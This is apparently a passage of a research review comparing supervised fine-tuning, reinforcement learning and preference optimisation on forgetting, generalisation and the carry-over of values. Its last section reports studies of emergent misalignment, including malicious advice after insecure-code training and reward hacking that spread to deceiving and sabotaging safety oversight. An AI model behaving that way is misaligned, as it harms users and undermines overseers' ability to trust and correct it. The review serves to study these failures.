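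### Fresh answers and closeness to the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that RL causes less forgetting than SFT because it solves a new task while staying close to the starting model. For example, if a task has two correct answers, A and B, a model could become always correct by moving all its probability to B, at a KL divergence of 6.9 from the starting model. It could also drop the wrong answers and keep A and B in their existing ratio, at a divergence of only 1.2. They prove that, under idealised conditions and with a right-or-wrong reward, RL converges to the closest always-correct solution, whereas SFT moves the model towards the answers in its training examples, whether or not these are close to what it already produces.

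They tested this by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They ran SFT and GRPO with dozens of settings each and no KL penalty, then measured the model on six unrelated tests. As the score on the new task rose, GRPO left the scores on the unrelated tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most steeply after training on mathematics.

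A small image network let Shenfeld and colleagues look for the cause of forgetting more thoroughly. They trained it to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. Any even digit was a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many different labellings were equally right. The KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task alone, predicted forgetting almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.96$, where 1 is a perfect fit). The size of the weight changes predicted it much less well ($R^2$ of 0.34 to 0.58). They then ran SFT on the correct labelling closest to the network's own outputs. The network forgot less than it did with RL, so the SFT loss does not itself cause the forgetting.

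RL trains on fresh samples from the model and lowers the probability of wrong answers, while SFT does neither. With the language model, they separated these two features. SimPO is a preference method similar to DPO but with no reference model. "1–0 Reinforce" samples answers, keeps the correct ones and applies the SFT loss to them.

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
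|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from outside the model | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |
| Fresh, from the model in training | 1–0 Reinforce: less forgetting | GRPO: less forgetting |

Where the answers came from determined the result. In the worked example, 1–0 Reinforce gives the same average pushes as RL, +0.21 for A and +0.0007 for B, even though it uses the SFT loss. SimPO did no better than SFT, so a preference loss alone gave no protection. However, the comparison between SimPO and SFT covers only one chemistry task, and its pairs contrast right and wrong answers without using human judgement.

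Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with larger models. For SFT, they trained on correct answers written by Llama 3.3 70B. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in percentage points. The number before each slash is the gain on the trained task, and the number after it is the average loss on other tasks, where a negative loss is an improvement. REINFORCE is a simple RL algorithm that doesn't compare an answer's reward with the average reward.

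| Trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown (arithmetic game) | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Fresh samples are therefore the most likely reason for RL's small losses.

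After SFT on Countdown, the same Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on general chat prompts fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. The model had probably begun to treat every prompt as a Countdown problem, much as the card-game models kept applying their old rule, so "forgetting" may be too strong a word for some of what SFT did.

The samples have to be refreshed during training. Chen and colleagues tried SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began. Training Qwen 2.5 1.5B on MMLU this way lowered its performance on other tasks by 14.0 points, compared with 0.5 for GRPO. When they collected new answers at the start of every pass over the data, SFT matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Sampling once per pass takes much less computation than sampling at every step.

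There is good evidence that training on fresh samples reduces forgetting, but the evidence that it does so by keeping the model close to its start is weaker, and the two groups disagree about it. Shenfeld and colleagues found a fairly strong link between KL divergence and forgetting in their language models ($R^2 = 0.71$). Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of only about 0.27 for a straight line. In some individual results, the model that moved less forgot more. On MMLU, for example, Llama 3.2 1B moved less after SFT on its own earlier answers than after SFT on the 70B model's answers (a KL divergence of 39 against 48), but it lost more on other tasks (34.6 points against 28.9).

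This benefit comes from sampling, so RLHF can have it but DPO on fixed pairs can't. SFT can have it too if it trains on new samples that have been filtered. But both groups rewarded correct answers rather than preferred ones, so neither tested RLHF. InstructGPT's RLHF stage also trained on fresh samples and still made the model worse on several public tests, so sampling alone can't be enough.

### Learning from a rejected answer

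Preference training also differs from SFT because it compares the preferred answer with a worse one. Suppose a DPO pair prefers B to some wrong answer W. The loss depends on $\log p_B - \log p_W$, which under a softmax equals the difference between the two logits. DPO therefore raises B's logit, lowers W's by the same amount, and leaves A's unchanged, whereas SFT on B would have lowered A's by 0.30. In a real network, A's logit would also move because all answers share the same weights, but nothing in the DPO loss directly suppresses it. If A had been the rejected answer, DPO would have lowered its logit by as much as it raised B's.

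Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested how much a model can learn from only the difference between preferred and rejected answers. They started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the smaller Tülu 3 model after its SFT stage. It solved 76.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 75.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and 44.4% for Llama 3.2 1B. DPO on pairs that preferred the 3B model's answers to the 1B model's raised Tülu's score to 81.5%, while SFT on the 3B model's answers made Tülu worse.

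The result held more widely. DPO on answers from Qwen 2.5 3B paired with answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B raised Tülu's average over eleven tests from 57.2% to 63.4%. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and GPT-4o as a judge, raised it to 63.0%. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on answers from older, weaker models. SFT on the preferred answers lowered its average over eight tests from 63.9% to 56.1%, while DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 64.5%.

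A simpler experiment by Geng and colleagues shows what the model learns from each kind of data. Before this training, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. They trained it on answers with a set number of headings.

| Training | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 9 | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
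| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to another with 3 | 6.1 |

SFT pulled the model towards three headings, while DPO taught it that more is better, although no answer in the pairs had more than three. This is generalisation beyond the data, but hardly what a developer would want, since the model turned almost every word into a heading. A comparison gives a direction and no stopping point. (SFT on nine headings also overshot badly, so SFT isn't pure imitation either.)

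Geng and colleagues explain the gains with a proof about a simple classifier. Each teacher's labels pull the student partly towards the truth and partly towards that teacher's own errors. Subtracting the worse teacher's pull from the better one's leaves a direction that points towards the truth on average. With many dimensions, the remaining errors are unlikely to line up with the student's. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of random pairs of teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy improve a student with 80% accuracy.

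In practice, the difference between the preferred and rejected answers must be informative. Gains grew with the gap in quality until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training on pairs that ranked a 72B model's answers above those of a 32B or 14B model made Tülu worse. DPO lowered the probability of both answers in those pairs, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were better than its own.

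Rejecting answers indiscriminately doesn't help either. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, with a linear loss, training a model to prefer each SFT example to one of its own samples gives the same average update as SFT. The updates that make the model's own samples less likely cancel out on average, because nothing marks one sample as worse than another.

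Of the proposed causes, learning from comparisons seems the most specific to preference optimisation, because DPO and RLHF both use comparisons and SFT can't do so without becoming a different method. Its benefit is also separate from protection against forgetting. The SimPO model learned from wrong answers and forgot as much as SFT, while Tülu learned from other models' fixed answers and improved on most of the eleven tests. The breadth of the data may explain the contrast, since Tülu trained on 271,000 varied prompts and the SimPO model on one subject. The preferences needn't come from humans. Geng and colleagues assumed that the larger model's answer was better, which matched GPT-4o's judgement 80.5% of the time.

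### When checking is easier than writing

RLHF usually does better than DPO, which is surprising if both learn from the same comparisons. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training data, and sampling from the language model doesn't add any. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same best solution if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the optimum.

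They then measured the difference by training open Pythia models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, keeping the two versions as similar as possible otherwise. The offline version was ordinary DPO. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post, and ran DPO on the summaries the reward model ranked highest and lowest. Both versions started from the same SFT model and used the same loss and number of steps. GPT-4o preferred the online model's summaries more often, and the lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as they varied the amount of data.

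Several familiar explanations did poorly:

- If extra samples simply made the optimisation easier, more of them should have helped. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate.
- If reward models gained from more varied data, the lead should have shrunk when all the comparisons came from the SFT model's own summaries. Online training still improved on DPO.
- If reward models were better only on unfamiliar text, they should have had no advantage on familiar text. They also predicted held-out comparisons from the same dataset better than DPO's implicit reward did.

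Swamy and colleagues propose instead that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for recognising one, and RL then only has to search among models that do well by that rule. DPO uses the same comparisons to learn directly how to write a good summary, which is harder. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the language model recognised good summaries about as well as one of equal size.

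The explanation also predicts that online training should lose its advantage when checking is as hard as writing. When Swamy and colleagues cut the summaries to two words, which leaves little to write, online training gained only about one point. It gained nothing when they replaced the preferences with a score for word overlap with a human reference summary. Checking a summary would then require the reference, and a model that had the reference could copy it.

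These are good tests, because the hypothesis could have failed them. They aren't conclusive, since a two-word summary differs from a normal one in more than the difficulty of writing it. The hypothesis also predicts that the lead should vanish with enough data, but there was no sign of that. Swamy and colleagues suggest the dataset was too small.

Here RLHF has this advantage and DPO does not, although both are preference optimisation. RLVR has it in a purer form, because a program does the checking and the check doesn't have to be learned. SFT can borrow it by training on samples that a checker has approved, but SFT doesn't itself provide the checker. The experiment compared two preference methods on summaries like those in the training data. It therefore shows why sampling with a reward model might beat DPO, but only by analogy why either might generalise better than SFT.

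### A limit on each update

PPO and GRPO restrict how far one round of training can change the model. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, gave SFT the same restriction. They keep a recent copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and for each token of the example answer they compute the ratio

$$q_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t})}$$

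Training raises $q_t$, but once the ratio passes $1+\epsilon$, the token stops contributing to the update. With $\epsilon = 0.28$, a token that starts at a probability of 0.001 reaches this limit at about 0.0013. It can rise further only after the copy is updated to match the model, so it needs about 24 new copies to reach 0.30. DFT reduces an improbable token's contribution to the update, whereas proximal SFT leaves it at normal strength until the token reaches the limit, then removes it until the copy is updated. The tokens that most often hit the limit were words like "wait" and "alternatively", which are common in long reasoning.

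Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on long mathematics solutions. The table gives average scores in percent, with Qwen before the slash and Llama after it. In the warm-up row, the models first went through a phase of ordinary SFT.

| Training | Mathematics (six tests) | Other questions (six tests) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 / 20.1 | 57.5 / 48.5 | 73.9 / 78.1 |
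| SFT | 48.0 / 36.8 | 58.5 / 53.3 | 54.4 / 33.5 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 47.1 / 34.5 | 57.7 / 51.8 | 55.4 / 34.2 |
| Proximal SFT | 47.0 / 35.9 | 59.3 / 57.5 | 73.0 / 69.8 |
| Proximal SFT after warm-up | 48.2 / 38.4 | 59.1 / 56.9 | 55.1 / 33.1 |

Models trained with proximal SFT improved nearly as much at mathematics as those trained with ordinary SFT, and they kept most of their ability to follow instructions. This retained ability accounts for most of proximal SFT's advantage on Qwen, where its lead on the other questions is under one point. On Llama that lead is about four points. Answers on IFEval, the instruction-following test, were limited to 4,096 tokens, so some of the loss after SFT may come from models that reasoned at length and reached the limit before finishing.

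The KL penalty did not protect either model from forgetting, which is some evidence against the idea that staying close to the starting model prevents it. However, Zhu and colleagues tried only one penalty strength and don't report how far each model moved from its starting point. In the warm-up experiment, some ordinary SFT beforehand was enough to remove the benefit on IFEval, and the careful training that followed did not restore it.

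How often the copy is refreshed also matters. When Zhu and colleagues never refreshed it, Qwen scored 76.5% on IFEval but only 13.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 11.3% before training. With a new copy every four steps, it scored 72.1% and 22.5%, matching ordinary SFT in competition mathematics and staying far ahead of it in following instructions. RLHF brought this kind of limit to language models, but the limit doesn't depend on preferences or rewards, and DPO in its usual form doesn't have one.

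## How the first stage shapes the second

Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers a model produces, and in most of the experiments so far, SFT had already shaped those answers. If the same RL would have produced a different result after a different SFT stage, the result can't be credited to RL alone.

### How often a model has to succeed

Suppose a program checks the answers, and a model has the same chance $p$ of solving a problem on every attempt. If GRPO samples eight answers, the chance that all of them fail is

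$$(1-p)^8$$

At a success rate of 1%, this is 92%. At 20%, it is 17%. Eight equal rewards teach GRPO nothing about correctness, whether the answers all fail or all succeed. The chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

which is 8% at a success rate of 1% and 83% at 20%. An SFT stage that moves a model from the first rate to the second gives RL about eleven times as many useful groups, even though 20% is still a poor score. More samples help, but slowly. With 16 answers per problem, a model with a 1% success rate still fails the whole group 85% of the time.

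RLHF is less prone to this problem, because a reward model gives almost every answer a slightly different score. DPO avoids it altogether, since every pair already has a preferred answer. But the answers in those pairs may be very different from what the model writes, which causes other problems.

### Reinforcement learning straight from a base model

Some base models succeed often enough to skip SFT. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights, to produce R1-Zero. Half of the reward was for a correct final answer and half for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. Over 10,400 training steps, with 16 answers sampled per question, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

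The starting score matters because a model that solved each problem 15.6% of the time would fail all 16 attempts in a group only 7% of the time. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true share of groups with no correct answer is higher, but this base model started from a good position.

The base model had also seen examples of reasoning, but during pretraining rather than SFT. Guo and colleagues write that the pretraining data included a substantial amount of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. They think this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions for RL to pick out and strengthen. R1-Zero was less successful as an assistant. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer and scored only 46.6% on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

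Other models make little progress in RL without a first round of SFT. This happened with the card game, and *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics. After SFT on solutions by DeepSeek R1, the model began RL with a training reward of about 60%. Two other methods skipped the separate SFT stage and mixed the example solutions into RL. Their reward began near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. The same methods did much better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was pretrained on far more mathematics. Limozin and colleagues did not try pure RL from the Llama base model, but its reward would presumably have started just as low.

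### Examples or comparisons on a fixed budget

A developer with money for a fixed number of annotations has to decide how to split them between example answers and comparisons. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied this choice with more than 1,000 training runs, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained separate models for summarising, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems, using SFT first and then DPO. They varied the budget from 100 to 20,000 annotations, and the share spent on examples from none to all.

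Below about 1,000 annotations, SFT alone did best. As the budget grew, the best mixes contained a larger share of preference comparisons, often three for every SFT example. On every task except following instructions, 5,000 annotations with a quarter of them SFT examples did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters SFT examples.

These results are based on the assumption that an example and a comparison cost the same. When GPT-4o produced the mathematics data, an example cost about twice as much as a comparison, which strengthens the case for comparisons. In mathematics, though, even the best mix was only modestly better than SFT alone.

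The share of examples could be much smaller, but not zero. DPO straight from the base model did little or nothing for the smaller models. At 8B, it eventually improved summaries and instruction following, but mathematics only modestly. With 10,000 annotations, using 1,000 as examples and the rest as comparisons improved the mathematics score by 15–20% over using them all as comparisons.

In one test problem that shows what was going wrong, two pairs of heels cost \$33 and \$66. A pair of boots costs five dollars more than both pairs together, so the boots cost \$104.

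- The base model gave \$200, with no working.
- After 10,000 comparisons, the model wrote numbered steps but got stuck repeating one of them.
- After 1,000 examples, it set out the steps properly but subtracted the five dollars instead of adding them, and answered \$94.
- After 1,000 examples and 9,000 comparisons, it answered \$104.

In a blog post on this research, Raghavendra concludes that a little SFT gives the model a style of reasoning, so that preference training can improve accuracy instead. A manual check of 50 answers supports the claim about style. The base model's main problem was that it answered without any reasoning steps, and DPO alone did not teach it the required format.

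The design of the mathematics experiment probably exaggerated this difficulty. A Llama model already trained with SFT wrote both answers in each pair, so in most pairs both answers probably used the step-by-step format. DPO learns only from the difference between two answers, so it was unlikely to teach a format that they shared. DPO also used a tenth of SFT's learning rate. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the difficulty to DPO's penalty on moving away from the reference model, but weakening the penalty improved mathematics scores only slightly.

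Whether preference training works without SFT also depends on the loss. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, trained Mistral 7B on up to 63,000 comparisons, with and without a first round of SFT on chat data. They compared DPO, KTO, IPO (a variant of DPO meant to overfit less) and CPO (which needs no reference model). Without SFT, DPO and IPO did worse than SFT alone on the conversations of MT-Bench, while KTO and CPO did about as well.

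KTO is better evidence than CPO that preference data can sometimes replace the SFT stage, because CPO's loss includes the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answers and KTO's does not.

SFT also had a drawback. In the table, the model with SFT alone scored 60.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Preference method | Without SFT first | With SFT first |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.1% | 59.9% |
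| IPO | 62.4% | 59.9% |
| KTO | 62.3% | 59.5% |
| CPO | 62.6% | 59.1% |

All four methods scored about three points higher on a test of knowledge without SFT. For DPO and IPO, however, SFT made the model better at conversation.

### Choosing examples for the stage that follows

Even when SFT gives RL enough successes to start from, some sets of examples prepare a model much better than others. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) drew two sets of equal size from one pool of correct solutions, fine-tuned a copy of OLMo 3 7B on each, and then gave both models the same RL. The solutions in one set used varied sequences of reasoning steps, such as splitting a problem into cases or checking a result, while those in the other used similar sequences.

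The SFT examples covered 63 puzzle families, and RL covered those and 321 more. On the 321 new families, the model fine-tuned on varied examples scored 16.9 points higher in pass@8 than the other model. Across the whole test, it solved 1,133 questions that the other model missed, while the other model solved 53 that it missed. It also did better on puzzles harder than any used in SFT or RL.

Examples from several teachers had a similar effect, even when RL was on a different subject. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on puzzle solutions and then trained it with RL on mathematics. After RL, the model scored 34.1% on MATH-500 when the puzzle solutions came from one teacher, and 65.1% when the same number came from twelve. Someone comparing the two stages would therefore get a very different picture of what RL can do depending on which set they used.

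The contrast between varied and similar routes is deliberately extreme, since nobody would normally choose the most repetitive examples. On public datasets, selecting for variety beat random selection and several other selection rules by a relative 1.2% to 10.8%. The result for the 321 puzzle families also comes from a single run of each model. The models all had the same number of RL steps, so one with a poor start might have partly caught up with more training.

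Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied examples produce more of the mixed groups that GRPO needs. Before RL, they tested two models on 64 mathematics prompts, with eight attempts at each. The model trained on varied examples had mixed results on 35 prompts and the other on 30, although the first was slightly less accurate on average. A difference of five prompts is weak evidence, but the idea is sound. A checkpoint that always solved 30% of the problems and never solved the rest would be 30% accurate but give GRPO no mixed groups. A checkpoint that solved every problem 20% of the time would be less accurate, but 83% of its groups of eight would be mixed.

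The best-scoring SFT checkpoint may therefore not be the best one to start RL from. A survey of SFT for reasoning by Yu and colleagues describes two studies in which earlier checkpoints made better starting points, and another that recommends choosing a checkpoint by its loss on held-out data or by pass@k at a large $k$. Ren and colleagues found that eight passes over the data beat one, but they tested SFT as the final stage, and how long to run SFT depends on what follows it. The survey also cites work on models that handle images, in which SFT helped later RL when the base model was weak and could harm it when the model was strong.

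### A bug that made SFT look weaker

Several recent papers report that blending SFT and RL into a single stage works better than running one after the other. Limozin and colleagues found that much of this advantage came from software bugs. To save memory, trainers split each batch of examples into parts and add up the gradients from all of them before updating the weights. In September 2024, a change to DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, broke this procedure. When the optimiser ran on the CPU, it received the gradient from the first part only, so most of every batch had no effect on SFT. A second, less harmful bug in another library, OpenRLHF, gave each part equal weight even when one contained far more text than another.

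The bugs weakened the baseline SFT models but did not affect the blended methods, which ran on different software. Fixing both bugs raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score after SFT from 48.3% to 54.0%. The next table compares the corrected models with the best blended method in each column.

| Training | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other subjects | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2% | 52.4% | 33.9% |
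| SFT, then RL | 57.0% | 59.9% | 43.7% |
| Best blended method | 53.2% | 62.5% | 21.5% |

The ordinary sequence scores much higher in mathematics, especially on Llama. Outside mathematics, one blended method still has the highest score, so the correction doesn't show which approach generalises better. That method's SFT baseline had a different problem. Its learning rate was ten times lower than the others used, which lowered its score by about 5.5 points.

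The faulty code was in general-purpose tools, so it may also have weakened SFT in other comparisons with RL, though Limozin and colleagues audited only the blended methods. The bug, which went unnoticed for a long time, and an ordinary difference in learning rate each changed the SFT score by more than five points, which is larger than some gaps between SFT and RL in the literature.

### Dividing the credit

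The development of DeepSeek R1 happens to include models trained with and without a first SFT stage and a first RL stage, in all four combinations, starting from the same base model. These are the scores on AIME 2024.

| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Without SFT | 15.6% | 77.9% |
| With SFT | 59.0% | 74.0% |

RL added 62 points to the base model but only 15 to the model that had already been through SFT. SFT alone added 43 points, and the model trained with both stages scored 4 points lower than the one trained with RL alone. The gains overlap because either stage can get this base model to reason at length. The gain attributed to RL therefore depends on whether it is measured from the base model or from the SFT model.

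The 4-point difference is not a fair measure of harm from SFT, because R1-Zero could write longer answers late in training and the other model also had a reward for keeping to one language, which Guo and colleagues found slightly lowered performance. On IFEval, R1-Zero scored 46.6%, the SFT model 71.7% and the model with both stages 72.0%, so the SFT model already had nearly all of the advantage over R1-Zero in following instructions before RL.

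In the card game, by contrast, RL depended on an earlier round of SFT. Subtracting the SFT score from the final score would attribute the whole improvement to RL, although RL without SFT produced no improvement. In the budget study, preference training for mathematics depended on SFT in the same way, but less strongly.

The claim that RL caused the generalisation is incomplete unless it specifies the starting model. An experiment that adds RL to an SFT checkpoint can show that RL improved that checkpoint, but not that RL would have done the same for the base model or for a checkpoint trained on other examples.

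The improvement from RL may also come from recovering ability lost during SFT, as it partly did in Jin and colleagues' card-game runs. *BuggyMLE* (2026) describes models trained to find faults in machine learning code and then tested on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test. SFT lowered the score and RL raised it to slightly above the base model's, so the two stages together changed it little.

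Something similar may explain the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B outside mathematics. RL raised its average there by 7.5 points, and about 70% of that gain came from one test, GPQA-Diamond, where the score rose from 24.6%, no better than guessing, to 40.6%. The SFT model had learned to write very long solutions, and RL shortened its answers during training from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700. The test limited answers to 8,192 tokens, so some of the gain may have come from the model finishing more of them, although nobody has checked this.

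The same limit applies to preference optimisation, because Kirk et al. and Karouzos et al. also started preference training from SFT models. The work on varied examples gives good reason to expect that different SFT models would have changed the size of the benefit.

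## Whether values and safe behaviour carry over from each stage

Most of the experiments on generalisation used games, mathematics or summaries. Developers also want a model to stay honest, obey the law and accept human control in situations its training never covered. No program can check this behaviour reliably, so researchers usually have another model grade it.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

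In the best-known case of SFT spreading far beyond its examples, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security vulnerability. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result known as emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational.

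The educational control matters most because SFT trained that model to write insecure code too. Only the apparent purpose differed, since supplying a vulnerability for a lesson helps the user and slipping one into ordinary code harms them. If SFT had taught only the code, both models should have behaved alike on other questions.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They used SFT to train models on these answers, then tested each model on 44 unrelated prompts and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned,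 while training on correct ones did not. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, which the grader classed as incoherent instead of misaligned.

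After SFT on insecure code, fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely. Wang and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to find an internal feature they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers.

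These results suggest that SFT selected a character that the base model could already write. This is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, but a character involves much more than a format because it includes behaviour that was absent from the examples. That is why a narrow dataset could have such broad effects.

The form of the data also matters. Vetter and colleagues found that training on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while training on synthetic instruction-response pairs based on the same content did. The pairs differed from the documents in both layout and authorship, so the result doesn't show which difference was responsible.

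### The same spread under reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues then trained the reasoning model o3-mini with RL instead of on bad examples, using a grader model that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance. This method is closer to RLHF than to RLVR because the reward came from a model's judgement, although no human preferences were involved. Misalignment increased as training went on, and some models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their chains of thought.

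A reward is a single number per answer, so it contains far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of both models that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. With SFT on GPT-4o, these versions became about as misaligned as the safety-trained ones. With RL on o3-mini, they became substantially more misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more for on-policy training. This explanation is plausible, but they tested the two methods on different models. For RL, they also reported the latest checkpoint that was still coherent enough, so the sizes of the two effects are not comparable.

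The grader in that experiment deliberately rewarded wrong answers, but MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a failure that could happen by accident. They gave models factual knowledge about reward hacks, which are ways of earning a reward without doing the task, and then ran RL in environments where such hacks worked. According to Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, the models learned to cheat and at about the same point began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks had a narrower effect, increasing deception and sabotage of oversight without causing broad misalignment.

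MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the spread with a form of inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the bad behaviour is what the user wants. This resembles the educational control for insecure code. In both cases the model still practised the same act, but the prompt gave an acceptable reason for it, which made the act weaker evidence of how the model should behave elsewhere. Both SFT and RL can therefore cause emergent misalignment, and changing the context can reduce it in both.

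### Opinions set by the first stage

Developers rarely train models on sabotage on purpose, so ordinary data is a fairer test of where a model's values come from. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions expressed by Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights throughout SFT and preference training. The models answered 550 questions on eleven contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

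SFT shifted models' opinions early in training, even with datasets that weren't meant to teach opinions. On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and nearly all of that shift happened in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and hardly changed the probability of a neutral one. The models picked up the slant of their examples, as 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

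Bhatia and colleagues then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO to the SFT models. They report that preference training on popular datasets caused "minimal to no value drift". They plausibly attribute this to the datasets, whose preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in style and seldom in the opinion expressed. To test this, they made 9,453 pairs whose answers took opposite sides. The table shows changes in the average probability of a supportive answer. UltraFeedback is one of the popular datasets, and the last row shows the results of training on the new pairs with the supportive answer preferred.

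| Topic and preference data | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, UltraFeedback | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration, UltraFeedback | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change, UltraFeedback | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Immigration, opposed pairs | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |

The DPO results fit this explanation very well. On immigration, DPO barely changed the model's support when the preference pairs differed in style, but raised it sharply when they differed in opinion and favoured support. When the pairs favoured opposition, which the SFT model seldom expressed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards it.

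The other two methods fit less well. SimPO's shift of 0.27 on climate change is larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration, and too large to call minimal. On immigration, neither PPO nor SimPO moved opinions further with opposed pairs than with ordinary ones. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to its KL penalty, and opinions did move more with a weaker penalty. It is safer to conclude that SFT sets a strong starting point, and that the algorithm and the contrast within the pairs both affect whether preference training changes it.

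The same reasoning would explain why DPO and PPO greatly changed how often models refused harmful requests in the study by Janiak and colleagues, where the preference data included safety examples. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as evidence that SFT is also the dominant influence on safety. The opinions a model states in chat are still a limited measure of its values, because it can act against them.

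### Learning a policy and learning to use it

Some developers give the two stages different jobs. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its early reasoning models, the o-series, to apply written safety policies:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Put the relevant policy in the prompt, let a model reason about a request and answer it, and keep the answers that a reward model with access to the policy rates well.
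3. Remove the policy from the prompt and run SFT on the reasoning and the answer.
4. Run RL, with the same reward model scoring new answers.

After step 3, the model has to recall the policy because the prompt no longer contains it. OpenAI says that SFT teaches the content of the policy and how to reason about it, while RL teaches the model to use its chain of thought more effectively. This is almost the reverse of the format claim, since SFT supplies the knowledge.

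OpenAI reported that the resulting model, o1, was better than GPT-4o at both refusing disguised harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It also reported that o1's safety training generalised well to out-of-distribution cases. But o1 had been through both SFT and RL and also differed from GPT-4o in its ability to reason, so its lead can't be credited to either stage.

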